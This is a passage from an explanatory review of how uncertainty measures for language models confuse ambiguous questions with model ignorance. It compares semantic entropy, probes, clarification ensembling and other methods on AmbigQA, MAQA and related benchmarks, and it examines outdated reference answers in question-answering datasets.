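| Semantic entropy | Spread of meanings in 30 samples | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Maximum sentence probability | Probability of the likeliest answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| SAR | Spread, with more weight on the words that matter most to the meaning | 0.73–0.86 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Iterative prompting | Whether the model changes its answer after seeing another one | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
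| Linear probe | Internal activations | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Neural-network probe | Internal activations | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Mutual information | Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Every measure did worse on the two ambiguous datasets. Mutual information fell the furthest. It was among the best measures on TriviaQA but no better than guessing on MAQA∗. Iterative prompting also did poorly, although it was designed for questions with several answers. Staliūnaitė and colleagues found something similar on the original AmbigQA, where iterative prompting predicted the errors of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with a PRR of only 0.014.

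The scores fell steadily as *H*(*p*∗) rose. On the most ambiguous questions, many measures ranked them in the wrong order more often than not. The theory would predict this if high entropy on these questions means that the model knows more answers.

The contrast was sharper in larger models. Among base versions of Gemma 3, the score for semantic entropy on TriviaQA rose from 0.78 with 1 billion parameters to 0.93 with 27 billion, while on MAQA∗ it fell from 0.69 to 0.52. The researchers suggest that the small model often knows none of the answers and guesses, so a wide spread still indicates ignorance. The large model's answers may vary because it knows several correct ones.

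Tomov and colleagues describe the results on ambiguous data as close to random, which is fair for MAQA∗ but too strong for AmbigQA∗, where semantic entropy reached 0.67. When they divided the AmbigQA∗ questions at a low threshold of epistemic uncertainty, semantic entropy from the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.78. They attribute this largely to the many AmbigQA∗ questions that are nearly unambiguous because one answer is far more common than the others.

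### Are Wikipedia counts a fair standard?

These scores depend on the assumption that a model should give each correct answer as often as Wikipedia mentions it. Some evidence supports this assumption. Earlier research found that language models' answer probabilities tend to follow how often facts appear in their training text, and the models in this study came closer to *p*∗ on facts with more mentions. Counts from two other large collections of text gave similar distributions and scores, so the results aren't peculiar to Wikipedia. But Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that a model would converge on these frequencies with unlimited data.

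But predicting what a model will learn from text is different from saying what it ought to believe. Heat, fuel and oxygen are equally good answers to the fire triangle question, however often Wikipedia mentions each. A model that always answers "oxygen" is always right, yet its distribution is far from *p*∗. The researchers assign a probability of 0.01 to any correct answer the model never gives, so its epistemic part would be about 2.18. A model that answers "heat" half the time and "carbon" the other half would do slightly better, at 2.14, even though it is wrong half the time.

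Tomov and colleagues found that the instruction-following versions of the models kept giving the same answer on most questions, so their entropy fell to zero. These versions also had much higher average epistemic uncertainty than the base versions. Part of that increase may reflect a tendency to settle on one valid answer rather than any missing fact. That tendency is a fault if the model's distribution is meant to match the text, but it is mostly irrelevant to a builder deciding whether to train a model to say "I don't know".

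The low scores on MAQA∗ are therefore weak evidence about how often knowledge labels are wrong. The impossibility result is more robust because it doesn't need the counts. It holds even if a builder cares only about how often the model gives a correct answer. With *p* = (0.6, 0.4), the model is always right if both answers are correct and wrong 60 percent of the time if only B is correct, and the samples don't show which is the case.

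### Repetition still helps to predict errors

Cole and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in 2023. They wanted a model to answer only when it was likely to be right, so they compared four confidence measures on PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model. Likelihood is the probability the model assigns to its answer. Repetition is the share of ten samples that match the model's most likely answer, and diversity is based on the number of different answers among the ten. Self-verification has the model judge whether its answer is true.

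On clear questions from Natural Questions, likelihood was slightly better than repetition at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.843 against 0.830. Self-verification scored 0.712. On AmbigQA, which mixes clear and ambiguous questions, likelihood fell to 0.731, while repetition fell only to 0.821. Diversity scored 0.767. The model could answer 26.2 percent of the AmbigQA questions at 80 percent accuracy using repetition, compared with 17.4 percent using likelihood. For a version of PaLM trained to follow instructions, the figures were 52.9 percent with repetition and 27.3 percent with likelihood.

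Most of this benefit came from the first few samples. On AmbigQA, repetition had an AUROC of 0.769 with three samples, 0.801 with five and 0.815 with eight, which is close to the result with ten.

The test counted an answer to an ambiguous question as correct if it matched any listed reading. A stricter version, which required the answer to fit the reading the model had stated, lowered repetition's AUROC only to 0.812.

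*MAQA* also reports encouraging results for sampling. It asked models to list all the correct answers to a question at once and measured how well several scores predicted whether the answers were right. The table gives AUROC for Llama-3-8B, a small open model. The first two scores use the probabilities of the first token, or word fragment, of each answer. Consistency measures how closely several sampled responses agree.

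| Measure | One answer | Several answers (MAQA) | Clear questions (AmbigQA) | Ambiguous questions (AmbigQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest token probability | 0.817 | 0.696 | 0.792 | 0.772 |
| Token entropy | 0.810 | 0.701 | 0.786 | 0.762 |
| Consistency | 0.875 | 0.852 | 0.823 | 0.825 |

The token-based scores lost about 0.11 to 0.12 on the multi-answer questions but only about 0.02 on the ambiguous ones. The researchers attribute this to the model's tendency to settle on one reading, which persisted even when they told it that a question had several answers. When they asked which religion has the most followers in Africa, where the answer depends on the source and the year, the model gave one answer in two wordings, "Christians" and "Christianity". The loss was therefore small because the ambiguity didn't make the model's answers vary much, not because the scores had detected it.

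Consistency barely fell on the multi-answer questions because the researchers asked the model for a full list of answers instead of just one. A model that knows all five original members of the Traveling Wilburys may alternate between them if asked for one, but it will give much the same list each time if asked for all five. The full list is then the single right answer, so variation between lists again suggests ignorance. This remedy isn't fully reliable, since one small Qwen model's consistency still fell from 0.816 on the single-answer questions to 0.621 on the multi-answer ones. It also works only if the builder knows that the question calls for a list.

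When a question has several correct answers and a model gives only one per sample, it repeats each answer less often. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that answers two questions 20 times each and is right 18 times on both. Asked for the active ingredient in Tylenol, it says acetaminophen 18 times, so its confidence in that answer is 0.9. Asked for an over-the-counter headache drug, it says acetaminophen six times and ibuprofen 12 times, so its confidence in acetaminophen is only 0.3, although it is right just as often.

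They measured the effect on 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six correct answers. As the number of correct answers rose from one to six, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy increased from 48.0 to 61.7 percent, but its average confidence, measured by consistency, fell from 51.3 to 35.9 percent. An 8-billion-parameter model's confidence fell by about a third as much.

Even so, consistency remained useful for ranking the larger model's answers. Its AUROC was 0.802 on the single-answer questions and 0.753 when all four types were mixed. Wang and colleagues also added up the probabilities of all the sampled answers, so that acetaminophen and ibuprofen would both contribute to the model's confidence. That raised the AUROC on the full mixture only to 0.767.

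### Predicting an error is not explaining a disagreement

These results are compatible because the studies evaluate the measures on different tasks. Cole and colleagues, Wang and colleagues and *MAQA* test whether a measure can predict that an answer is wrong. Tomov and colleagues test whether it can predict the distance between two distributions, and their proof concerns whether it can separate the causes of disagreement. A measure can predict wrong answers well and still fail completely to separate those causes.

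Suppose a model answers 200 questions. On 100 of them, its samples all agree, and 90 of those answers are correct. On the other 100, its samples disagree. Fifty of these are questions it can't answer reliably, and it gets 20 right. The other 50 are ambiguous questions that it understands well, and it gets 40 right on at least one reading.

If the model answers only when its samples agree, its accuracy rises from 75 to 90 percent. Agreement between samples is useful for separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.70. But a builder who labeled all 100 questions with disagreeing samples as unknown would mislabel the 50 ambiguous ones. The builder couldn't detect this from the AUROC, which measures only whether samples tend to agree more on right answers than on wrong ones.

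Cole and colleagues found a similar contrast in their own data. Repeated samples predicted the model's errors well but barely predicted which AmbigQA questions human annotators had marked as ambiguous. To predict ambiguity, the team tried counting the different answers, measuring the share of samples that disagreed with the main answer, and asking the model directly whether the wording was ambiguous. The best method was right 58 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for labeling every question as ambiguous.

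Newer models haven't changed this. Staliūnaitė and colleagues used a Llama model to get their near-chance result for semantic entropy on AmbigQA. They also tested simpler measures on the same samples. The number of distinct meanings identified ambiguous questions with an AUROC of 0.54. The probability gap between the two most common meanings scored 0.46, so reversing its ranking would give only 0.54. Results for other models were similar.

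Learning to recognize ambiguity doesn't reliably help with recognizing ignorance either. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* trained probes on 1,000 AmbigQA questions with ambiguity labels, then used them to judge a model's confidence in its answers.

They improved on ordinary probes in only 8 of the 2026 paper's 12 settings, compared with 11 of 12 for probes trained on artificially induced ignorance. Where they did worse, AUROC often dropped severely.

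The difference between ambiguity and ignorance matters more for labeling than for abstention. An assistant that declines to answer the Giants question because its samples disagree leaves one question unanswered, and it might reasonably have asked which team the user meant anyway. But a wrong "unknown" label becomes a training target. For labeling, it is therefore best to treat disagreement between samples as a reason to examine the question further.

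## What other signals separate an ambiguous question from an unknown one?

When a model's sampled answers disagree, a builder can't tell from their frequencies alone whether the model is guessing or the question has several readings. The builder can look for other evidence by rewording the question, adding a candidate answer to the prompt, reading the model's internal activations, or asking the model whether the question is ambiguous. On AmbigQA, the main test for these methods, the better methods reach an AUROC of about 0.7, which is enough to pick out questions for review but not to label them automatically.

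### Clarify the question, then sample again

If a model's answers to a question about the Giants vary, the cause may be that the question doesn't say which team it means. One way to test this is to name the team and ask again. If the answers stop varying, the wording was the cause. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) turns this test into a four-step measurement.

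1. A language model, the clarifier, writes several versions of the question, each of which specifies one reading.
2. The model under test answers each version several times, ten in their experiments.
3. A program groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the answers to each version. The average of these entropies is the disagreement within versions.
4. The program computes the entropy of all the answers together and subtracts the average from step 3. The remainder is the disagreement between versions.

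The total uncertainty about the answer *Y* is the sum of two parts, *H*(*Y*) = *I*(*Y*; *C*) + *H*(*Y* | *C*), where *C* is the clarification. Hou and colleagues attribute *I*(*Y*; *C*), the disagreement between clarified versions of the question, to ambiguity, and *H*(*Y* | *C*), the uncertainty that remains after clarification, to ignorance. The same formula is used to compare several models, with *C* as the choice of model, but there disagreement counts as ignorance.

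The answers in this table are invented, with two versions of each question and ten answers to each version.

| Case | Answers to version 1 | Answers to version 2 | Total | Between versions | Within versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giants, and the model knows both teams | One football season | One baseball season | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Giants, and the model knows only football | One football season | Two baseball seasons, five times each | 1.04 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
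| Ashby Fen library, reworded | 1907 six times, 1911 four times | 1907 six times, 1911 four times | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Ashby Fen library, with a needless distinction between the first library and the present building | 1907 | 1911 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| A country that borders France, reworded | Belgium five times, Spain five times | Belgium five times, Spain five times | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

The results in the first three rows are correct. In the second row, the average of 0.35 doesn't show which team the model is unsure about, but the entropy for each version does. A builder could then give the two readings different labels.

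In the fourth row, a bad clarifier adds details that push the model's guesses apart, which can make ignorance look like ambiguity. In the last row, the model has learned two correct answers and alternates between them, but the method counts all its uncertainty as ignorance. Hou and colleagues assume that ambiguous wording is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty, which isn't true of questions with several correct answers. They also acknowledge that their second part departs from the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, and they focus on the first.

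In a sample of 200 AmbigQA questions answered by GPT-3.5 Turbo, the disagreement between clarified versions identified ambiguous questions better than semantic entropy did. Its AUROC was 0.717 when GPT-4 wrote the clarifications and 0.671 when a small Llama model trained on AmbigQA for the task wrote them, compared with 0.549 for semantic entropy. With GPT-4's clarifications, disagreement averaged 0.67 for ambiguous questions and 0.28 for clear ones, so the clarifications often changed the answers to clear questions too.

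The score rose to 0.898 when the researchers used the readings that AmbigQA's annotators had written. That figure is too optimistic, because the annotators' list of readings is also what makes a question ambiguous in the dataset. It still suggests that writing the clarifications is the weakest step. On AmbigInst, a set of instructions that ChatGPT had deliberately made ambiguous, GPT-3.5 Turbo's own clarifications were enough for an AUROC of 0.813. Hou and colleagues attribute the difference to the ambiguities in AmbigInst being explicit, while some in AmbigQA appear only after reading several Wikipedia pages.

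### Degrees of similarity between answers

When answers are grouped by meaning, two answers either match or don't. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (Walha, Gruber and colleagues, 2025) keeps the split between and within versions but allows degrees of similarity. Its spectral method converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and fills a matrix with the similarity of every pair of answers. It then scales the matrix's eigenvalues λ to add up to 1 and computes their entropy, −Σ λ ln λ.

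Suppose half the answers are A and half are B, with similarity *s*. The two nonzero eigenvalues are (1 + *s*)/2 and (1 − *s*)/2. If A and B have nothing in common, *s* is 0 and the entropy is 0.69, as before. If they nearly agree, with *s* at 0.9, the entropy is only 0.20. This measure suits answers such as "somewhat high" and "moderate", but it may suit dates less well, because 1907 and 1911 can have similar embeddings even though at most one is right.

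Walha and colleagues compared the methods with GPT-4o as the clarifier. The table gives AUROC for identifying ambiguous items.

| Dataset | Answering model | Semantic entropy | Input clarification ensembling | Spectral method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | Phi-4 | 0.533 | 0.635 | 0.692 |
| AmbigQA | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.461 | 0.595 | 0.604 |
| AmbigInst | Phi-4 | 0.606 | 0.717 | 0.864 |
| AmbigInst | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.559 | 0.697 | 0.860 |

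The spectral method gained a lot on the artificial instructions but little on real questions. The difference of 0.009 for Llama 4 Maverick could easily be due to chance, since there were only 200 AmbigQA questions.

A later paper that uses the spectral split, *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026), cautions that the split measures how much answers vary under the chosen clarifications, not how ambiguous the question is. It adds that estimates from small samples are biased. Small samples also bias the simpler version of the split. If a model guesses at random among five answers, and a builder collects ten answers to each of ten equivalent versions of a question, chance alone produces a between-version part of about 0.21 on average.

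A more basic gap is that neither team separately tested the within-version part, which knowledge labels depend on. Both teams checked the between-version part against ambiguity labels and the total against the model's errors. The total predicted errors well. For Phi-4 on TriviaQA, the spectral version had an AUROC of 0.919, compared with 0.847 for semantic entropy.

### Let the model supply the missing detail

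Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity*, ask the model under test, rather than a separate clarifier, to make the question more specific, then measure how much its uncertainty falls. Given "How many pages in a brave new world?", one model asked about the 1932 edition of Aldous Huxley's book.

Kim and colleagues measure the model's uncertainty about the words of the question, not about its answers. At each token of the question, they take the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token, and *H* is the average of these entropies over the whole question. The information gain is the *H* of the original question minus the *H* of the rewritten one. If the gain exceeds a threshold, they say that the model perceives the question as ambiguous, regardless of how annotators labeled it.

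They tested the measure indirectly, by using it to choose questions for training a model to ask for clarification. They then scored how well the model spotted ambiguous questions in new datasets, using F1, which combines the share of ambiguous questions it caught with the share of its requests that were justified. On TriviaQA questions that GPT-4o had made ambiguous, Llama-2-7B scored 75.7 when trained on questions with a high gain, 72.1 when trained on a random sample of the questions that annotators had marked as ambiguous, and 70.3 when trained on those with the smallest gain. The order was the same on three other datasets.

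So the gain carries some information about ambiguity, but it can also rise just because a rewrite adds predictable words. Once a question contains "Aldous", the next word is almost certainly "Huxley", and such predictable words lower the average entropy whether or not they clarify what the question means. Testing rewrites that add predictable but irrelevant details would show how much of the gain comes from this effect.

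The procedure also needs labels. Kim and colleagues computed the gain only for questions the model had handled incorrectly, which they identified using AmbigQA's reference answers and ambiguity labels. A low gain can mean either that the question is already clear or that the model doesn't know enough to add anything useful.

### Put a candidate answer in the prompt

A model that is guessing may copy an answer it finds in the prompt, but a model that already knows several correct answers is less likely to change its reply when it sees one of them. In 2024, Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used this difference to measure ignorance, with a method called iterative prompting. The builder samples an answer, adds it to the prompt, asks the question again and repeats the process.

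Staliūnaitė and colleagues describe the resulting score as the divergence between the joint distribution of successive answers and what it would be if the answers were independent. For two rounds, that is

*I* = Σ *p*(*a*₁, *a*₂) ln [*p*(*a*₁, *a*₂) / (*p*(*a*₁) *p*(*a*₂))].

Suppose a model outputs 1907 six times in ten and 1911 four times in ten. *I* is 0.67 if the model always repeats the year given in the prompt, and zero if that year doesn't change the odds.

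The score did badly on questions with several correct answers when Tomov's team tested it, and it also does badly at finding ambiguous wording. Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it identified ambiguous AmbigQA questions with an AUROC of 0.54. One likely reason is that a candidate answer also suggests how to read the question. If the prompt to the Giants question mentions a baseball season, a model that knows both teams has good reason to switch from football to baseball. The score counts that change as ignorance, even though the model changed its answer because it understood the hint. Like semantic entropy, the score also fails to detect ignorance when a model always gives the same wrong answer.

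In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) first checked whether a language model can learn to treat hints differently. They trained a model of about 100 million parameters on artificial questions made of binary digits. The first digit of each question gave its type, further digits identified it, and the answer was 0 or 1. Questions of one type had a fixed answer that the model could memorize. For the other type, the answer was random each time the question appeared.

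When the model hadn't memorized the answer to a fixed question, it gave 0 and 1 about equal probability, as it did for random questions. The researchers then put a copy of the question and an answer before the prompt. This raised the model's probability for that answer on fixed questions, even if the answer was wrong, but didn't change its probabilities on random ones. The hint therefore distinguished unmemorized fixed questions from random ones, although the first digit had already indicated each question's type to the model.

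Ordinary text has no such marker, so the team used a larger model as a stand-in for the truth to decide which kind of uncertainty was present. After "Vänern is the largest lake in", a small model may be unsure of the next word while a large one is confident, which suggests the small model lacks a fact. After "Vänern is", both should be unsure, because many continuations are reasonable.

One method takes the small model's most likely next tokens for each prompt. It places the prompt and one candidate token before a second copy of the prompt, with a document separator in between, and records the lowest entropy that any candidate produces. With LLaMA models of 7 and 30 billion parameters, this score predicted with an AUROC of 0.71 whether the larger model was confident, compared with 0.56 for the small model's ordinary entropy. With models of 30 and 65 billion parameters, the score reached 0.61.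 It failed on the Pythia family of models, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.54. In a test with the 7- and 30-billion-parameter models, removing the separator lowered the AUROC from 0.68 to 0.56.

These tests were easier than labeling real questions because Ahdritz and colleagues left out tokens on which the larger model's confidence was in a middle range, and studied single tokens rather than whole answers. Using a larger model as the standard would also mislabel questions like the one about the Giants if that model always assumed football. The larger model would look confident, and a small model that alternated between two correct readings would seem to lack knowledge.

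### Read the model's activations

Ahdritz and colleagues got much better results from probes. A linear probe on the activations of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model predicted whether the 65-billion-parameter model would be confident, with an AUROC of 0.93 on new Wikipedia text. Though trained only on Wikipedia, it scored 0.79 to 0.88 on computer code, European Parliament proceedings and a question-and-answer site. When the team included the borderline tokens it had left out, accuracy on Wikipedia fell from the high 80s to about 75 percent.

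Recognizing that a question has a second reading is harder. Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested two sets of activations from the Llama model at the last token of its answer, one from the final layer and one from a middle layer. The table compares them with the best single score based on sampled answers.

| Dataset | Final layer | Middle layer | Best score from samples | Source of the ambiguity labels |
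|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.55 | Crowd workers |
| TriviaQA | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.57 | A language model |
| NatConfQA | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.59 | Conflicts between sources |

Activations have a clear advantage only on AmbigQA. The researchers suggest that label quality explains the difference. They labeled TriviaQA with the error-prone automatic method of Huang's team, and its mistakes would hide part of any real signal. NatConfQA has only 234 training questions, and its labels mark disputed facts instead of unclear wording. So it is unclear whether the activations track ambiguity in general or something specific to AmbigQA.

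Staliūnaitė and colleagues then used predicted ambiguity to improve the prediction of errors. They trained a classifier to estimate the probability *â* that a question is ambiguous, and two small networks, called experts, to predict errors from uncertainty scores such as semantic entropy. One expert, *E*ᵤ, specializes in clear questions and the other, *E*ₐ, in ambiguous ones. The final prediction is a weighted mixture:

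*ĉ* = (1 − *â*) *E*ᵤ + *â* *E*ₐ.

The aim is to treat high entropy as a warning when the question is clear and discount it when the question is ambiguous. The table gives PRR for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with no ambiguity information, with the classifier's estimate, and with the dataset's own labels instead of the estimate.

| Dataset | Uncertainty score | No ambiguity information | Predicted ambiguity | Dataset's labels |
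|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | Semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 |
| AmbigQA | All six scores combined | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 |
| TriviaQA | Semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.673 |
| TriviaQA | Iterative prompting | 0.204 | 0.568 | 0.196 |
| TriviaQA | All six scores combined | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.788 |
| NatConfQA | All six scores combined | 0.499 | 0.577 | 0.967 |

Several of the largest gains probably have little to do with ambiguity. On TriviaQA, predicted ambiguity nearly tripled the PRR of iterative prompting, while the labels the classifier was trained to predict slightly lowered it. The researchers suggest that a probability carries more information than a yes-or-no label. But the classifier may also have learned other signs that an answer is wrong, such as an obscure subject. The rise on AmbigQA with the human labels is a safer estimate of what knowing about ambiguity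 adds. It was from 0.421 to 0.471 for semantic entropy and from 0.555 to 0.575 for all six scores.

The 0.967 on NatConfQA has a different cause. The scoring accepted both "yes" and "no" for questions with conflicting evidence, so every answer to those questions counted as correct. Anyone who knew the labels could predict most of the results without measuring uncertainty.

In the Pac-Man example, a related model that also used predicted ambiguity lowered the estimated chance of error from 73.8 percent to 0.0 percent. That is a large change given that the classifier rated the Pac-Man question only slightly more likely to be ambiguous (0.53) than a clear question about the number of lines in a sonnet (0.44).

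### Ask the model

The simplest approach is to ask the model whether the question is ambiguous. Su and Cardie did this with ten models on 1,000 AmbigQA questions and compared the models' judgments with what they did when asked only to answer. The table gives percentages for five of the models. A model that guessed at random would average 50% across the first two columns.

| Model | Ambiguous questions judged ambiguous | Clear questions judged clear | Average | Asked for clarification on ambiguous questions |
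|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 48.2 | 61.9 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 38.1 | 59.2 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 94.1 | 54.6 | 0.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 69.6 | 62.2 | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 31.8 | 50.8 | 1.9 |

Su and Cardie conclude that models often recognize ambiguity but don't show it. The models did almost always give a direct answer, but the evidence that they recognize ambiguity is weaker. Although GPT-4.1 caught three quarters of the ambiguous questions, it judged only 47.8 percent of the rewritten questions to be clear, and annotators had written those to remove the ambiguity. No model averaged above 62.2 percent. Some of the rewritten questions may still be ambiguous, because AmbigQA's annotators applied uneven standards, but a builder could not use the models' judgments as labels.

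Supplying Wikipedia passages mostly made the models more likely to call a question clear. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 38.1 to 64.2 percent on clear questions but fell from 80.3 to 62.4 percent on ambiguous ones. Su and Cardie suspect that the models treat the passages as a sign that the question has an answer and don't search them for other readings of the question.

Asking a model how confident it is that a question is ambiguous doesn't help much either. When Hou and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5 Turbo on AmbigQA, the AUROC was 0.550. These models are old, and newer ones may judge better.

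A builder also needs to know whether a model can tell its own ignorance from a flaw in the question. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, tested 18 models on UA-Bench, a collection of about 3,500 questions. A model could answer, say that the question had no definite answer ("data uncertain"), or say that the question was sound but beyond its abilities ("model uncertain"). "Data uncertain" was correct for questions that nobody could answer as written, and "model uncertain" was correct for any answerable question that the model would otherwise get wrong.

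Ren and colleagues calculated an F1 score for each kind of uncertainty. On questions that required factual knowledge, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 69.8 for flawed questions but only 4.0 for its own limits. Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0 and 29.0. A model that replied "data uncertain" to everything would score 66.7 for flawed questions, so both models beat that baseline only slightly. GPT-4o had the best average, with 78.2 for flawed questions and 66.6 for its own limits.

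Models confused ambiguous and unknown questions in both directions. One question asked which joke someone removed from Wikipedia's page on dragons on a leap day before 2008. It has a definite answer, but models that didn't know it often called the question vague. Another question asked for the total weight of chocolate that two people made, without giving either person's output. Some models introduced symbols for the missing quantities, then attributed their failure to find the values to their own inability.

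Models that reason at length before answering were often worse at this. On hard mathematics, the non-reasoning version of a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 84.8 for recognizing its limits and the reasoning version scored 0.0, although the two solved about the same share of problems. Ren and colleagues suggest that training for reasoning teaches a model to expect a solution, so when it fails, it looks for a fault in the question.

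Training can make models better at identifying why they can't answer a question. The researchers altered mathematics problems to make some too hard and others incomplete, then rewarded two models for giving the right reason when they declined to answer. On the factual questions, which weren't part of the training, one model's score for recognizing its limits rose from 35.6 to 54.1 and the other's from 7.6 to 20.7.

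The factual half of UA-Bench is an imperfect test of ambiguity. Its unanswerable questions come from one dataset and include philosophical ones, such as what people born deaf hear when they think. These look quite different from its answerable questions, which require several steps of research. A model that confuses even these two groups is unlikely to do better with the Giants question, which is only missing one word.

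### What the methods cost

The AUROC figures in this table come from different models and samples, so small differences between them mean little.

| Method | Work for each question | Labels needed | AUROC for ambiguity on AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input clarification ensembling | One call to the clarifier, then ten answers to each version | None for the split, but Hou and colleagues' clarifiers learned from AmbigQA examples | 0.60–0.72 |
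| Spectral method | The same, plus an embedding of each answer | None for the split | 0.60–0.69 |
| Information gain | One rewrite and a reading of both versions | Reference answers and ambiguity labels, to select the questions | Not measured |
| Iterative prompting | Several rounds, one after another | None | 0.54 |
| Probe on activations | One answer, with access to the model's internals | Ambiguity labels for training | 0.71–0.73 |
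| Asking the model | One call | None | 0.55 |

Clarification takes by far the most compute. Walha and colleagues allowed up to ten versions of a question, which means up to 100 answers. For a dataset of 10,000 questions, that could come to a million answers, ten times as many as ordinary labeling with ten samples requires. A builder could avoid most of this sampling by clarifying only the questions on which the model's answers disagree, but would then miss every ambiguous question that the model always interprets the same way.

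A trained probe takes almost no compute to run. However, the evidence for it comes from AmbigQA, which has about 10,000 human-labeled training questions, and a builder with different kinds of questions would probably have to collect new labels.

### When the model can't see the second reading

The hardest case is a model that has learned too little to detect the ambiguity. Kim and colleagues give the example of an AmbigQA question about a "national championship", which could refer to tennis, golf or another sport. A model can detect the ambiguity if it has learned about several of these championships, but will treat the question as clear if it has learned about only one.

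Such a model can't supply the missing clarification or detail, and when asked, it will say that the question has one meaning. If it also gives the same answer every time, nothing in its behavior suggests a problem. The knowledge label then depends on whether the reference answer is about the championship it knows.

A model may lack the knowledge to see that a question is underspecified, but nobody has measured how common this is. Ren and colleagues mention the possibility, but they excluded such cases from UA-Bench to keep the two sources of uncertainty separate.

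The builder can remedy this by using a stronger model or a search tool to list the readings, then testing the weaker model on each one. This would show that the weaker model knows the tennis champion but not the golf champion. The method still fails if the stronger model also overlooks a reading, as GPT-4 evidently did on many AmbigQA questions.

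## When a fact has changed, is the model ignorant or out of date?

Even a question with only one reading can get a wrong label if its answer has changed since someone wrote the reference. Natural Questions contains the query "what city is the next winter olympics in", with the reference answer "Beijing". In *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) list it among the outdated questions in popular datasets and give the 2025 answer as Milan. That answer is now outdated too, because the Milan Games took place in February 2026. The next Winter Olympics are due in 2030 in the French Alps, which are a region rather than a city.

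### Three dates

A match or mismatch with the reference answer can mean different things depending on the reference answer's date, the model's training cutoff and the day of scoring. The standard labeling procedure uses none of these dates. The table uses invented cutoffs and model answers to show the errors this can cause with the Olympics question.

| Reference answer | Model's cutoff | Model's answer | Day of scoring | Label from matching | What the answer shows |
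|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing (2019) | 2021 | Beijing | 2021 | Known | The model knows the fact, which is still true |
| Beijing (2019) | 2021 | Beijing | December 2026 | Known | The model knows what was true at its cutoff, but the fact has drifted |
| Beijing (2019) | 2024 | Milan | 2025 | Unknown | The model is right and the reference is outdated |
| Beijing (2019) | 2024 | Beijing | 2025 | Known | The model gives an answer that expired before its cutoff |
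| Milan (2025) | 2021 | Beijing | 2025 | Unknown | The model knows what was true at its cutoff |
| Milan (2025) | 2025 | Milan | December 2026 | Known | The model and the reference are equally outdated |
| Milan (2025) | 2025 | Oslo | 2025 | Unknown | The model doesn't know the answer |

An outdated reference answer does the most harm to a model that is up to date. A model that answers "Milan" in 2025 is correct, but the procedure marks it as ignorant and trains it to say "I don't know". A model with the same cutoff that still answers "Beijing" is marked as knowing the answer.

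Replacing every reference with today's answer would correct both of these labels, but a model with a 2021 cutoff would then count as ignorant.

The Olympics question is further complicated because the organizers choose hosts years in advance. They chose Milan in 2019, so a model with a 2021 cutoff may know the hosts of both the 2022 and the 2026 Games and lack only today's date. Most changes of coach or company owner are not decided that far ahead.

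### How much of a benchmark is out of date?

*When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) measured how many reference answers had expired in five common benchmarks. A language model picked out the time-sensitive questions, and a search program looked up their current answers on July 18 and 19, 2025. An automatic check then compared the current answers, the reference answers and the replies of eight models. In the table, the share of the whole benchmark is the product of the two columns before it. The last column shows the share of time-sensitive questions on which a model's reply matched the current answer but not the reference answer.

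| Benchmark | Released | Time-sensitive | Outdated, among time-sensitive questions | Outdated, in the whole benchmark | Current answer marked wrong, range across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2.2% | 37.1% | 0.8% | 9.2–19.9% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 13.8% | 63.8% | 8.8% | 7.6–17.1% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10.2% | 24.2% | 2.5% | 9.5–24.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 19.6% | 36.9% | 7.2% | 8.1–23.1% |
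| SelfAware | 2023 | 11.2% | 28.3% | 3.2% | 10.5–22.5% |

The figure of 63.8 percent for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, must be too high. GPT-4o-mini's replies agreed with the current answer on 77.8 percent of the time-sensitive questions and with the reference on 73.3 percent, so they agreed with both on at least 51.1 percent. The reference can't be outdated on those questions, so at most 48.9 percent of the references can be outdated.

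The other figures are also approximate. Human checkers accepted 89.5 percent of 105 sampled search results. In a separate sample of 150 questions, the classifier found every time-sensitive one, but about a sixth of the questions it flagged were evergreen.

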